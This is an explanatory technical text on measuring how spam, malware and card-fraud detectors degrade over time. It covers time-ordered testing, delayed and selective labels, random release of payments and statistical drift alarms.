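*The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) concluded that the new mail was no harder to filter than the old and that "spammers have not defeated content-based filters". The private corpora make this plausible, since they came from the same two people's mail as the year before. But the filters had also changed, and they received corrections throughout the test. The comparison therefore shows that filters under constant correction kept pace with spammers, but not how well an uncorrected filter from 2005 would have performed. Guerra and colleagues came closer to measuring this with old releases of SpamAssassin.

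### TESSERACT's three constraints

Cross-validation remained widespread in malware research more than ten years after the first TREC spam track. Pendlebury and colleagues re-tested two well-known Android malware classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. DREBIN is a linear model that uses features from an app's code and its declared permissions. MaMaDroid builds a statistical model of how an app's functions call one another. Published F1 scores for such classifiers had reached 0.99, which suggested that little work remained to be done on Android malware.

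Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test.

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- In each test period, the malicious and the legitimate apps must come from the same dates. If the malware is older, a classifier can score well by recognising old versions of Android's programming interface.
- The share of malware in the test data must be close to its share in real use.

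The researchers took 129,728 apps, dated January 2014 to December 2016, from AndroZoo, a public archive that collects Android apps from Google Play and other markets. Of these, 12,735, about 10%, were malicious, and the researchers kept the malicious share between 8% and 12% in every month. Published estimates of the real share ranged from 6% to 18.8%, so 10% was a rough compromise. An app counted as malicious if at least four antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it, and as legitimate if none did. The researchers left out apps with one to three detections, about 13% of the archive, which probably made the test easier. Cormack had refused to delete hard messages from the spam corpora because doing so would make the test easier. The collection stops in 2016 partly because an earlier study had found that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle.

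The table compares F1 scores for four ways of dividing the same collection, always with 10% malware in both training and test data.

| How the apps were divided | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and legitimate apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

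DREBIN lost more than a third of its F1 in the realistic setting, and MaMaDroid lost more than half. Some of the loss may come from a smaller training set, since the cross-validated classifiers were trained on all three years and the time-ordered ones on 2014 alone. Over the two test years, MaMaDroid flagged only 274 legitimate apps but missed 5,689 malicious ones. Its precision fell far less than its recall, so users who judged it by its false alarms would hardly have noticed the decline.

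### How the share of malware changes the score

The condition on the share of malware matters because precision depends on the base rate. On a balanced test of 5,000 malicious and 5,000 legitimate items, a detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1% flags 4,500 malicious items and 50 legitimate ones, so its precision is 4,500 ÷ 4,550, or about 99%. If only 1 item in 100 is malicious, the same detector flags 90 of the 100 malicious items and 99 of the 9,900 legitimate ones in a test of 10,000, so its precision is 90 ÷ 189, or about 48%.

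| Share of malicious items | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 48% | 0.62 |
| 0.2% | 15% | 0.26 |

The last row uses the share of fraud in the card payments that Carcillo and colleagues studied. A fraud team that relied on a balanced test would expect about one in a hundred of its alerts to be false, but at this rate of fraud more than eight in ten would be.

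A high share of malware in the test set can also hide a classifier's decay. MaMaDroid's published F1 of 0.99 came from a test with 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware for both training and testing, DREBIN had an F1 of 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, even in the correct time order. Neither did noticeably better than a program that flagged every app, which would have had a precision of 90%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.95.

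The condition applies only to the test data, and developers may train on any mixture of malware and legitimate apps. More malware in the training data makes a classifier more likely to flag an app, which raises recall and lowers precision. Pendlebury and colleagues held back the last four months of 2014 to choose the mixture, so they used no information from the test years. With half the training apps malicious, MaMaDroid's F1 over the two test years rose from 0.32 to 0.53, but the number of legitimate apps it flagged rose from 274 to 4,160.

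### Area under time

A time-ordered test produces a series of scores, one for each month or other period after training stops. Pendlebury and colleagues condense the series into a single number, the area under time (AUT):

AUT(*f*, *N*) = [1 / (*N* − 1)] × Σ [*f*(x_{k+1}) + *f*(x_k)] / 2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

Here *f* is any performance measure (such as F1), *N* is the number of test periods, and *f*(x_k) is the score in period *k*. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores, then averages the results. A detector with a perfect score in every period has an AUT of 1.

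Suppose a detector's F1 is 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 in the four months after training. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.50, and the mean of these three values gives an AUT of 0.63. The ordinary mean of the four scores is 0.625, which differs slightly because AUT gives the first and last months half the weight of the others.

An AUT is hard to interpret without its time span, because a longer test usually includes more decay. AUT also ignores the order of the scores. The same four scores in reverse, rising from 0.4 to 0.8, also give 0.63, although one detector is getting worse and the other is improving. Every period counts equally, even one with few items. In the TESSERACT data, the last three months contain fewer apps than the others, and Pendlebury and colleagues say this contributed to the drop in scores at the end.

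They recommend computing each month's score from that month's items alone. A cumulative score, which pools all items since training stopped, gives a smoother curve but can be misleading on its own. A sharp failure in month 20 would hardly change a score that still included the 19 good months before it.

Measuring over time changed the ranking of the classifiers. MaMaDroid had the highest published F1 score of the three. In cross-validation on the new data, DREBIN matched a deep-learning model that used the same features. But over the 24 test months, the deep-learning model had an AUT of 0.64, against 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. DREBIN was ahead for the first few months, so a company that retrained often might still prefer it.

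### Later and larger datasets

Several members of the team later extended the study in its journal version, *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They dropped MaMaDroid because it had performed so poorly. They also added Windows programs and PDF files, where they found less drift, so malware detectors do not always decline as steeply as DREBIN did. The team also warned researchers against treating 10% malware as a universal benchmark. They put the share of malware in the whole AndroZoo archive at 16.3% in 2023, compared with 18.8% in the earlier study.

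*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) covers just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, for which the archive had no usable entries. About 37% are malicious. These belong to 1,380 families, except for more than 150,000 that the researchers could not assign to a family. Only ten families appear in every year up to 2024. The researchers trained four kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year to test the models on apps from the same period. They called 2016–2017 "near" and 2018–2025 "far". The table gives the average results of LightGBM, a model built from many decision trees.

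| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Legitimate apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Near (2016–2017) | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| Far (2018–2025) | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

As in TESSERACT, the classifier got worse because it missed more malware, while false alarms became rarer. Haque and colleagues think legitimate apps changed less than malicious ones. Results differed widely between years, with standard deviations of 0.28 for the near years and 0.27 for the far ones. F1 fell sharply from 2016 to 2017, recovered in 2019–2022 without retraining, and dropped again from 2023 to 2024. Tests ending in 2018 and 2022 would therefore have led to different conclusions about how long a detector lasts.

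Some of this change may come from how the researchers sampled apps. They aimed for 50,000 malicious and 50,000 legitimate apps a year but found too little malware in 2017, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Scarcer malware lowers F1 even when a detector's error rates stay the same, and both sharp drops in F1 ended in those years. The rate of missed malware does not depend on how common malware is, and its rise from under 2% to more than half shows that most of the decay is real, though the timing of the drops is less certain.

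LAMDA's starting point also slightly favors the detectors. The held-back test includes apps from December 2013, but the models trained on apps from 2014, so some of the training apps are newer than those test apps. The researchers also chose the 4,561 features using apps from all years, which a developer in 2014 could not have done, though this matters less than training on later labels would.

On an older Android collection, API Graph, the same type of model fell from 0.86 to 0.67 in the near test and was at 0.68 in the far one. Decay there seems to have levelled off. The two collections cover different years, so the difference in decay may reflect the period, the sampling or both, and neither establishes a general rate.

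TESSERACT's sampling has the opposite drawback. It holds malware near 10% every month, which isolates changes in what the apps look like but removes prior shift from the test. The swings in the share of spam in Fawcett's mailbox suggest how much prior shift alone could change a deployed detector's precision. The sample also counts each app once, however many people installed it.

A time-ordered test also relies on correct dates. Pendlebury and colleagues used the date recorded in each app's code file, as the archive's maintainers recommended. They compared it with the date VirusTotal first saw the app for roughly 25,000 apps, and all of them matched, but this covered only about a fifth of the collection. They advise discarding impossible dates, such as those in the future, and checking whether an app uses features that did not exist on its supposed date. An error of a few months matters little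 in the middle of the training period, but near the boundary with the test period it can put a new family into the training data and bring back the leak that the time order was meant to prevent.

### The attackers in old data

Even when every sample is dated correctly, the attackers in a time-ordered test were reacting to other detectors. People who wrote Android malware in 2015 and 2016 were trying to get past the antivirus products and app-store checks of the time. Unless those defenses resembled DREBIN, the malware authors had no reason to remove the features it relied on. DREBIN's AUT of 0.58 therefore measures how well it would have detected malware if attackers had not been reacting to it. If a large app store had installed it in January 2015, malware authors could have submitted apps, seen which ones failed and changed them, so the apps submitted in February would have been different.

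The error can affect rankings as well as scores, as the crude filter in the two-feature example showed. The 2005 spam track may contain a similar distortion. Some of the open-source filters were in common use, so spammers had reason to work around them, but hardly any spammer can have tried to defeat an experimental compression model. That model's lead may be partly due to its being new. The track's data can't show how much, because spammers got no feedback from the filters during the test.

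Pendlebury and colleagues describe deliberate evasion as an artificially created worst case of concept drift. They argue that researchers should correct errors in the time order and malware share of their tests before testing defences against evasion. This makes sense because a defence that raises F1 from 0.60 to 0.70 on shuffled data may gain nothing in a test with the correct time order and a realistic share of malware.

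Past evasion also affects the labels. In TESSERACT and LAMDA, an app that no antivirus engine flags counts as legitimate. The year-long wait gives engines time to detect many malicious apps they first missed, but malware that they all still miss is labeled legitimate in the test. If a new detector caught it, the detection would count as a false positive.

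## Estimating error when true labels come late or never

A time-ordered test uses items whose true labels are already known. A bank checking how well its detector worked yesterday has few such labels, because most of yesterday's frauds have not yet been discovered. Verification latency is the delay between a detector's decision and the arrival of the true label. Nguyen, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2022) measured it in a working system in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*. Only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. Most blocks came within a week to ten days. Cardholders reported some frauds themselves, sometimes weeks after the payment.

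How long a tester must wait depends on who supplies the label. Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, left seven days between their training and test data because investigators' verdicts arrive about a week late. Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, describes a 60-day gap at the payment company Stripe, which predicts whether a cardholder will dispute a payment as fraudulent. The gap is longer because cardholders can take two months to notice fraud. In his example, Stripe puts a model into use on 31 December, when the newest payments in its test data are already two months old.

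### Counting unreported fraud as legitimate

Suppose a bank estimates its detector's error without waiting for all the true labels. As in the earlier example, it has 200 frauds a day, and its detector raises 100 alerts, 40 of them correct. Investigators check the alerts the same day, but the bank learns of the other 160 frauds only when cardholders report them, and counts them as legitimate until then. In the table, reports are assumed to arrive as fast as the card blocks that Nguyen and colleagues measured, with 90% in by the tenth day. This assumption is probably optimistic, since their figures include cards that the detector itself had flagged.

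| Time since the payments | Missed frauds reported | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 2 of 160 | 95% |
| One day | 48 of 160 | 45% |
| Ten days | 144 of 160 | 22% |
| After every report | 160 of 160 | 20% |

On a chart of recall by day, the latest days would always look best, even while the detector was getting worse.

If nobody checked the alerts and the flagged payments went through, the bank would underestimate precision instead. After one day it would know of 12 of the 40 frauds it had flagged, so precision would appear to be 12% when it was really 40%. Recall would be about right (12 of 60 known frauds, or 20%), because reports would arrive equally fast for flagged and missed frauds. Spam folders make precision look too high, because a message that nobody rescues counts as spam. If a filter puts 1,000 messages in the folder, 50 of them legitimate, and recipients rescue only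 10, its apparent precision is 99% instead of 95%.

*Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual rule, under which a payment counts as genuine if no cardholder has disputed it after a set number of days. Some of these payments are frauds that both the detector and the cardholder missed. Recall measured under this rule therefore tends to be too high, and waiting longer does not remove the error completely.

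The delay also affects which measures a bank can use from day to day. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) recommends tracking the share of checked cards that prove fraudulent, which investigators know by the end of the day. If 40 of the 100 cards they check are fraudulent but only 50 cards suffered fraud that day, the highest possible share was 50%, so the detector achieved 80% of the maximum. The 80% is a fairer measure of the detector than the plain 40%, but the bank can't calculate it until it learns the total number of fraudulent cards, so the paper reserves it for tests on past data.

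### Antivirus verdicts that change

Malware labels arrive sooner, since VirusTotal scans a file as soon as someone submits it, but the first verdicts are often wrong. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) studied 1.1 million files submitted between January 2012 and June 2014. They rescanned the doubtful ones at least eight months after collection ended and counted a file as malicious if four or more of 32 engines flagged it. Among files scanned several times, 29.6% gained detections from at least five engines between the first scan and the last, while only 0.25% lost that many. Early labels therefore err mostly by passing malware as legitimate.

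First-day labels count a detector's early catches as false alarms. Miller and colleagues found 6,873 files that no engine flagged at first but that proved malicious on the final labels. Their own detector, with some help from simulated human reviewers, caught 44% of these, or about 3,020 files, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate files overall. It also flagged 2% of the 61,213 legitimate files that no engine had flagged at first, or about 1,220. About 71% of its alerts in the two groups were correct on the final labels, but all of them would have counted as false alarms on the first day's labels.

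Labels assigned long after a file first appears are the right ones for scoring a detector, but a developer can't train on labels that do not exist yet. Miller and colleagues require the training labels, as well as the training files, to be older than the test files, which they call temporal label consistency. They retrained a model every week, tested it on the following week's files, and varied only the labels and the order. The table shows the share of malware detected when the model wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate files.

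| Order of the files | Labels used in training | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Final | 92% |
| In time order | Final | 92% |
| In time order | Final, available one week after a file appears | 84% |
| In time order | Final, available four weeks after a file appears | 80% |
| In time order | Only what the engines had reported by then | 76% |

Putting the files in chronological order made almost no difference by itself, whereas in the TESSERACT study it lowered DREBIN's F1 by more than a third. Frequent retraining probably explains the contrast. Last week's correctly labelled files usually include a relative of this week's malware, while DREBIN was trained on files from 2014 and then used for two years without retraining. Miller and colleagues point out that the rows for one and four weeks are upper bounds, because some malware escapes every engine for longer than that. At a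 false positive rate of 0.5%, labels from the future raised measured detection from 72% to 91%.

TESSERACT used settled verdicts for training as well as testing, so its time-ordered scores may still overstate how well a classifier trained at the end of 2014, with the labels available then, would have performed. The overstatement is probably smaller than in Miller and colleagues' tests, since only the last months of a one-year training period would have had immature labels.

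Researchers differ on how long verdicts take to settle. *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024) found that the engines improve mostly in the first 30 days and remain poor at detecting some families after that. An earlier study that Miller and colleagues cite found that 66% of malware was detectable within a day, 72% within a week and 93% within a month. Pendlebury and colleagues allowed about a year, based on other work. These figures are compatible if most verdicts settle quickly and a minority take many months. That minority matters most to a tester because it contains the malware that current products handle badly.

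Even a settled file can change its label under a voting rule. The set of engines in VirusTotal's reports varies, which disrupts any rule that requires a fixed number of votes, according to *Maat* (2020). *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) gives examples from a small hand-labelled collection with ten malicious apps, scanned in July and again in November 2019. One app kept the same number of votes only because one engine switched its verdict to malicious and another switched to benign. Two other apps lost correct votes because the engines that cast them were missing from the later report. A tester who downloads labels once can't see these changes, and downloading them again a few months later may change a detector's score even if the detector is the same.

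### Labels that the detector prevents

Labels are selective when they exist only for items that a detector let through, or only for those it flagged. If a company blocks a payment, no cardholder disputes it, so the company never learns whether it was fraudulent. An analyst can examine a blocked file later, because the file still exists.

Manapat illustrates the consequences with two Stripe models. Stripe trains the first on payments from 2013 and begins blocking every payment that scores above 50. A year later it trains a second model with the same features, algorithm and amount of data, and the new model performs much worse, both in validation and in use. Manapat explains that the first model had blocked the frauds that were easiest to recognise, so the second could learn only from those the first had missed. He accepts that fraudsters also adapt, but argues that adaptation does not account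 for so large a drop. He gives no figures for the decline, but the mechanism does not depend on its size.

Suppose a detector scores a million payments, of which 90,000 are fraudulent, and blocks 100,000, including 80,000 of the frauds. Of the 900,000 payments that go through, 1.1% are fraudulent, compared with 9% of all payments. A replacement model trained on the payments that went through would learn from 10,000 frauds, all of which the old model scored as safe, and from none of the 80,000 it blocked.

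Testing the replacement on the same payments is no better. The old detector's recall on them is zero because it let them all through. If the replacement catches 5,000 of the 10,000 remaining frauds, its apparent recall is 50%. Its true recall could be as low as 6%, if it misses all the frauds that the old detector blocked, or as high as 94%, if it catches them all. More data of the same kind would not narrow this range.

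### Releasing a few payments at random

Stripe addressed this by letting through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked. The example above comes from Manapat's explanation of the method, which uses invented figures. In that explanation, the company releases each of the 100,000 payments that score above 50 with a probability of 5% and waits to see which ones cardholders dispute.

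| | Score up to 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Payments let through | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Frauds among those let through | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Weight of each payment let through | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated frauds | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Each released payment represents 20 payments, itself and 19 that the company blocked. The 5,000 released payments are a random sample of those above the threshold, so precision needs no weights and is 4,000 ÷ 5,000 = 80%. For recall, the 4,000 observed frauds represent 4,000 × 20 = 80,000. The company knows of another 10,000 frauds below the threshold, so recall is 80,000 ÷ 90,000, or about 89%.

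The general estimator allows each payment its own release probability. Let p_i be the probability that the company lets payment *i* through, and r_i equal 1 if it did so and 0 if not. Let y_i equal 1 if the payment was fraudulent, and f_i equal 1 if the policy under test would block it. Then

precision = Σ (r_i / p_i) f_i y_i ÷ Σ (r_i / p_i) f_i

recall = Σ (r_i / p_i) f_i y_i ÷ Σ (r_i / p_i) y_i

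Blocked payments have r_i = 0 and drop out of the sums, so their unknown labels do not matter. Over many random draws, r_i / p_i averages 1 for every payment, so each sum is correct on average. This works only if the company knows every p_i and none of them is zero. If it never releases payments that score above 95, weighting cannot correct for their missing labels. The company must also record the score, the release probability and the action taken when it makes the decision, because it can't reliably reconstruct them later.

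Releasing a uniform 5% of the payments above the threshold spends most of the money on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat refines this by lowering the release probability as the score rises, so the company releases many payments just above the threshold and perhaps one in 10,000 at a score of 100.

| Score | Release probability | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Genuine |
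| 45 | 1 | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | Genuine |
| 65 | 0.20 | 5 | Fraud |

Under a policy of blocking above 50, the blocked payments have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 56%. All fraud has a total weight of 6, so recall is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. The company can also use the same four rows to evaluate policies it has never tried. Blocking above 40 would give a precision of 60% and a recall of 100%, and blocking above 62 would give a precision of 100% and a recall of 83%. One set of released payments can be used to evaluate any number of models and thresholds, whereas an experiment that splits traffic between two models compares only those two.

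Manapat recommends releasing most payments near the threshold because the model is least certain there. This reasoning holds only if the scores behave like probabilities. In Carcillo and colleagues' data, only 0.35% of the cards that scored about 0.5 were fraudulent, compared with 62% of those above 0.99, so the outcome was hardest to predict near the top of the scale. A company would do better to base its release probabilities on the fraud rate it has observed at each score.

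### What random release costs

The estimates vary by chance, and they vary more when the company releases fewer payments. If the released payments are independent, the standard error of a precision of 80% is about 0.6 percentage points with 5,000 payments and 4 points with 100. Manapat imagines a risk team with a monthly budget of $10,000 for fraud that it deliberately lets through. If the average fraud costs $50, the budget covers 200 frauds. At 80% precision, that is about 250 released payments, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points. Releasing payments also benefits honest customers, since 1,000 of the 5,000 payments released in the example were genuine purchases that the detector would have refused.

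Very unequal weights make the estimates less stable. Stripe tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, and its first curves jumped about because single payments with high scores, each with a weight of up to 10,000, entered or left the window. In the example with a million payments, one genuine payment with a weight of 10,000 would raise the estimated number of payments above the threshold from 100,000 to 110,000 and lower estimated precision from 80% to 73%. A steep release curve therefore reduces fraud losses but makes the estimates less accurate.

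To put error bars on the estimates, Manapat suggests drawing rows from the table at random, with replacement, and recalculating precision and recall perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is, but it can be too narrow if some weights are very large, because a rare payment with a large weight can't appear in any of the draws if it happened to be blocked.

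The calculation also assumes that one payment's outcome does not depend on another's. Fraudsters break this assumption by trying the same card repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues found four further payments within a day on about two thirds of compromised cards. Stripe therefore treats a whole checkout session as one event and releases or blocks all its payments together.

Random release gives a sound estimate of the current detector's error, but it does not solve the problem of adversarial drift. It recovers the labels of payments that people attempted while blocking was in force, although Manapat describes the aim as estimating the payments that would have occurred without any blocking. As in any test on past data, the people attempting those payments were reacting to the old detector, not its replacement. The estimate of a replacement's error therefore applies to its first day in use, before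 people react to it.

### Fast labels from investigators, slow labels from cardholders

Many banks score payments after approving them and send the riskiest to investigators. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues modelled this arrangement with the payment company Worldline, using more than 75 million online card payments from 2013 to 2015. The arrangement produces two streams of labels. Investigators return verdicts the same day, but only on the roughly 100 cards that the current detector scores as most suspicious, so these labels are recent but biased. Labels for all other payments arrive later, when cardholders dispute them or the waiting period ends, so they cover a broader range of payments but may be out of date.

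The researchers trained models on each stream and on both, assuming a delay of seven days. The table gives average results for 2014–2015. The ranking score is 1 minus the ranking error used in the TREC spam track, so higher is better.

| Labels used in training | Precision of alerts | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' verdicts only | 73% | 0.87 |
| Delayed labels only | 57% | 0.94 |
| Both, pooled in one model | 61% | 0.91 |
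| Both, in two models whose scores are averaged | 77% | 0.94 |
| Every payment from the past week, labelled at once | 63% | 0.96 |

No bank could obtain the fresh labels used in the last row, but comparing it with the row for delayed labels shows the effect of a week's delay. The two models trained on similar amounts of data, and the one with fresh labels was six points more precise. The model trained on investigators' verdicts had far fewer labels but did even better on alerts, because the verdicts concentrate on the risky payments that the model has to tell apart. For the same reason, it was the worst at ranking payments in general. Pooling the streams diluted the verdicts among millions of ordinary payments. Daily precision varied widely (the standard deviations were above 20 points), partly because precision rises on days with more fraud, but the differences between models were statistically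 significant.

A bank that judged its detector by the investigators' verdicts alone would measure its precision accurately but learn nothing about its recall. Weighting can't fix this as it does at Stripe. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried to correct the model trained on verdicts by giving each payment a weight inversely related to its probability of selection, and alert precision fell from 73% to 68% on the 2014–2015 data and from 73% to 59% on the 2013 data. They explain that the riskiest payments are the most likely to be selected, so the weights reduce the influence of the examples that matter most for alerts. Part of the drop may come from the different type of random forest they used for the weighted version. Weighting did help when they selected payments at random from those above €500.

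A more basic obstacle is that investigators check only the top 100, whereas Stripe gives every payment some chance of release. Most payments have no chance of being checked, so no weighting can make the checked ones represent them.

Testing such a system on past data requires care, because each model would have sent different cards to the investigators. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore gave each model the recorded labels of the cards it ranked highest, as if investigators had checked them. They also hid the card's identity from the models, because a model could otherwise have earned credit for later frauds on a card that the bank would have blocked after the first. The data still contain only payments that earlier blocking rules had allowed, so the labels exclude any payments blocked at that stage.

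### When random release is not acceptable

Random release is easiest to justify when the harm is a modest sum of money that someone can refund. In the frauds that Manapat describes, the merchant bears the loss once the cardholder disputes the payment, so a payment company that releases suspect payments is spending merchants' money unless it compensates them. Random release is much harder to justify for a bank transfer in which a criminal may be persuading someone to send their savings, or for a file that may be ransomware. Files and emails usually don't need to be released, because they can be labeled without anyone being harmed. A company can have analysts examine a random sample from the quarantine, or run the sampled files on an isolated machine.

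A bank can also ask investigators to check a random sample of payments, including those the detector did not flag. This would reveal missed frauds sooner than waiting for disputes, and the sample would be free of the detector's bias. But fraud is rare, so the sample must be large. In the bank with 200 frauds a day, the detector misses 160 among the 99,900 payments it does not flag. Investigators would have to check roughly 62,000 of these payments to find 100 missed frauds, enough for an estimate with a standard error of about 10%. At 100 payments a day, this would take the whole team 20 months, leaving nobody to check alerts.

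Carcillo and colleagues tested a smaller version, in which investigators used five of their 100 daily checks on randomly chosen payments. Detection was significantly worse than when they used all 100 on the riskiest payments. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, five random checks a day find about one fraud every 100 days. The researchers judged the random checks by whether they improved detection, not by what they revealed about the detector's errors. They also cite work showing that random sampling is better than sampling uncertain cases at catching changes in regions where a model is confidently wrong.

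Reviewers also make mistakes, and these distort estimates more when the event is rare. Miller and colleagues simulated a reviewer who recognises 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate files. Their system still worked fairly well, detecting 82% of malware instead of 89%, because it sent only suspicious files for review. But a random sample of 10,000 unflagged payments would contain about 16 frauds. A reviewer with the same error rates would report 14 of them, along with 499 genuine payments. Correcting for this would require knowing the 5% rate very precisely, since an error of 0.1 percentage points changes the expected number of false reports by ten. Investigators who telephone the cardholder should do much better, although a customer in the middle of a scam would confirm the payment as genuine. They could also ask about blocked payments.

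The other substitute is simulation, either of feedback on real items or of the items themselves. Miller and colleagues simulated their reviewers by revealing the final label of a real file, and the TREC organisers simulated delayed and partial feedback from users. Prati and de Faria's framework for delayed labels also addresses the timing of labels. Results from simulated feedback depend on the assumed delay, and the simulation doesn't correct final labels that are wrong or selective. In fraud detection, simulating the payments as well would provide a true label for every payment, including the blocked ones. Carcillo and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this reliably for card payments, because both genuine and fraudulent payments are very diverse and change unpredictably. A simulated fraudster uses only methods that a programmer has thought of, so the simulation can't estimate how much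 fraud of an unknown kind a detector is missing.

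## Detecting drift after deployment

Full estimates of a detector's error arrive late, so companies also run drift alarms, which are statistical tests that warn when recent data differ from earlier data by more than chance would explain. Some alarms compare error rates, which requires true labels. Others compare only the detector's scores or the items' features, which are available immediately but show only indirectly whether the detector is failing.

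A drift alarm can be false or late. Changing its threshold reduces one fault and worsens the other, so a fair comparison of alarms sets them all to the same false-alarm rate. Alharbi and Syed (2026) plan such a comparison on the EMBER2024 files in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*. They will count the weeks from the start of a significant drop in performance to each alarm.

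### Alarms that need labels

Gama and colleagues proposed the drift detection method (DDM) in 2004. After each labelled item, DDM updates the detector's error rate p_i over the *i* items so far, and its standard deviation:

s_i = √[p_i (1 − p_i) / i]

DDM also stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest. It gives a warning when

p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 s_min

and an alarm when

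p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

After an alarm, a new model replaces the old one and learns from the items that arrived since the warning.

Suppose a detector has misclassified 5% of its first 1,000 labelled items, its lowest error rate so far. The standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points, so the warning level is 6.4% and the alarm level 7.1%. If the detector then starts misclassifying 10% of new items, DDM gives a warning after about 165 of them and an alarm after about 395. If the same jump comes after 100,000 items, the alarm takes about 2,800 new items, because DDM averages the recent errors with a much longer record of low error.

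ADWIN, the adaptive window that Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, avoids this by forgetting. It keeps a window of recent results and considers many ways to cut the window into an older part with n_0 items and a newer part with n_1. If the error rates of the two parts differ by at least

ε = √[ln(4n / δ) / (2m)], where n = n_0 + n_1 and m = 1 / (1/n_0 + 1/n_1),

ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and discards the older part when its error rate differs from that of the newer part by more than a threshold, ε. The user chooses δ, which limits the probability of discarding data at any one step when the error rate has not changed. With δ = 0.002 and 1,000 items in each part, ε is 12 percentage points, so ADWIN would miss a rise from 5% to 10%. With 10,000 items in each part, ε is 4 points, and ADWIN would detect the same rise. A second formula for ε uses the variance of the results and gives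 a lower threshold when errors are rare.

Neither method can react before the labels arrive. For this reason, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, consider error-rate alarms of limited use against malware. If undisputed payments count as genuine in the meantime, the error rate counts missed frauds as correct decisions.

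### Alarms that need only scores or features

Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current loan applicants resemble those on whom a credit score was developed. The bank divides the scores into bins and compares the expected share e_i of applicants in each bin with the actual share a_i:

PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) × ln(a_i / e_i)

Suppose 80% of payments used to get a low score and 20% a high one, and now the shares are 60% and 40%. The low bin adds (0.60 − 0.80) × ln(0.60 / 0.80) = 0.058 to the population stability index, and the high bin adds (0.40 − 0.20) × ln(0.40 / 0.20) = 0.139, for a total of about 0.20. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 mean little change and values above 0.25 a large one, so this is a moderate shift.

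The rule of thumb doesn't account for sample size. Even if nothing has changed, the index averages about (number of bins − 1) × (1/n + 1/m) for samples of *n* and *m* items. With ten bins and 100 items in each sample, that average is 0.18, which looks like a moderate shift but is due to chance.

With large samples the index can instead miss drift caused by opponents, because they are a small part of the traffic. The bank in the confusion table raises 100 alerts among 100,000 payments a day, 40 of them correct. Suppose it flags everything above a fixed score, and the fraudsters behind those 40 payments learn to stay below it. Recall drops from 20% to zero, but the share of payments above that score drops only from 0.10% to 0.06%. Calculated on two bins, one above the score and one below, the index is 0.0002.

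Other tests have the same difficulty. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the bank's case, the gap at the threshold is 0.04 percentage points, but a test at the usual 5% level with 100,000 payments in each sample needs a gap of about 0.6 points to reject. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the scores in one sample would have to move, on average, to match those in the other.

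Both tests handle one number at a time. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole feature vectors with a similarity function *k*, which is 1 for identical items and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average *k* within the old sample + average *k* within the new sample − 2 × average *k* between them

One way to detect drift is to compare how similar items are within an old sample and a new one with how similar they are across the two. If both samples come from the same population, the difference is close to zero. Another method is to train a classifier to tell old items from new ones. If it does no better than chance, the features it uses show no drift.

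A change in the data does not always harm the detector, as the December mail in the first section showed. Kalný and colleagues tested how well several measures of drift matched later losses of accuracy for six malware families in EMBER2024. Their measures compared the rules of decision trees trained on successive periods. Only one combination, which used two-month periods and compared how heavily the trees relied on each feature, correlated positively with the losses for every pair of families. No method was best for all pairs.

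### Rejecting individual files

An alarm on a whole week's files doesn't identify which files the detector has misjudged. Conformal evaluation tests each file separately. Jordaney and colleagues brought it to malware detection in 2017 with the system Transcend, and Barbero and colleagues refined it in 2022 as Transcendent.

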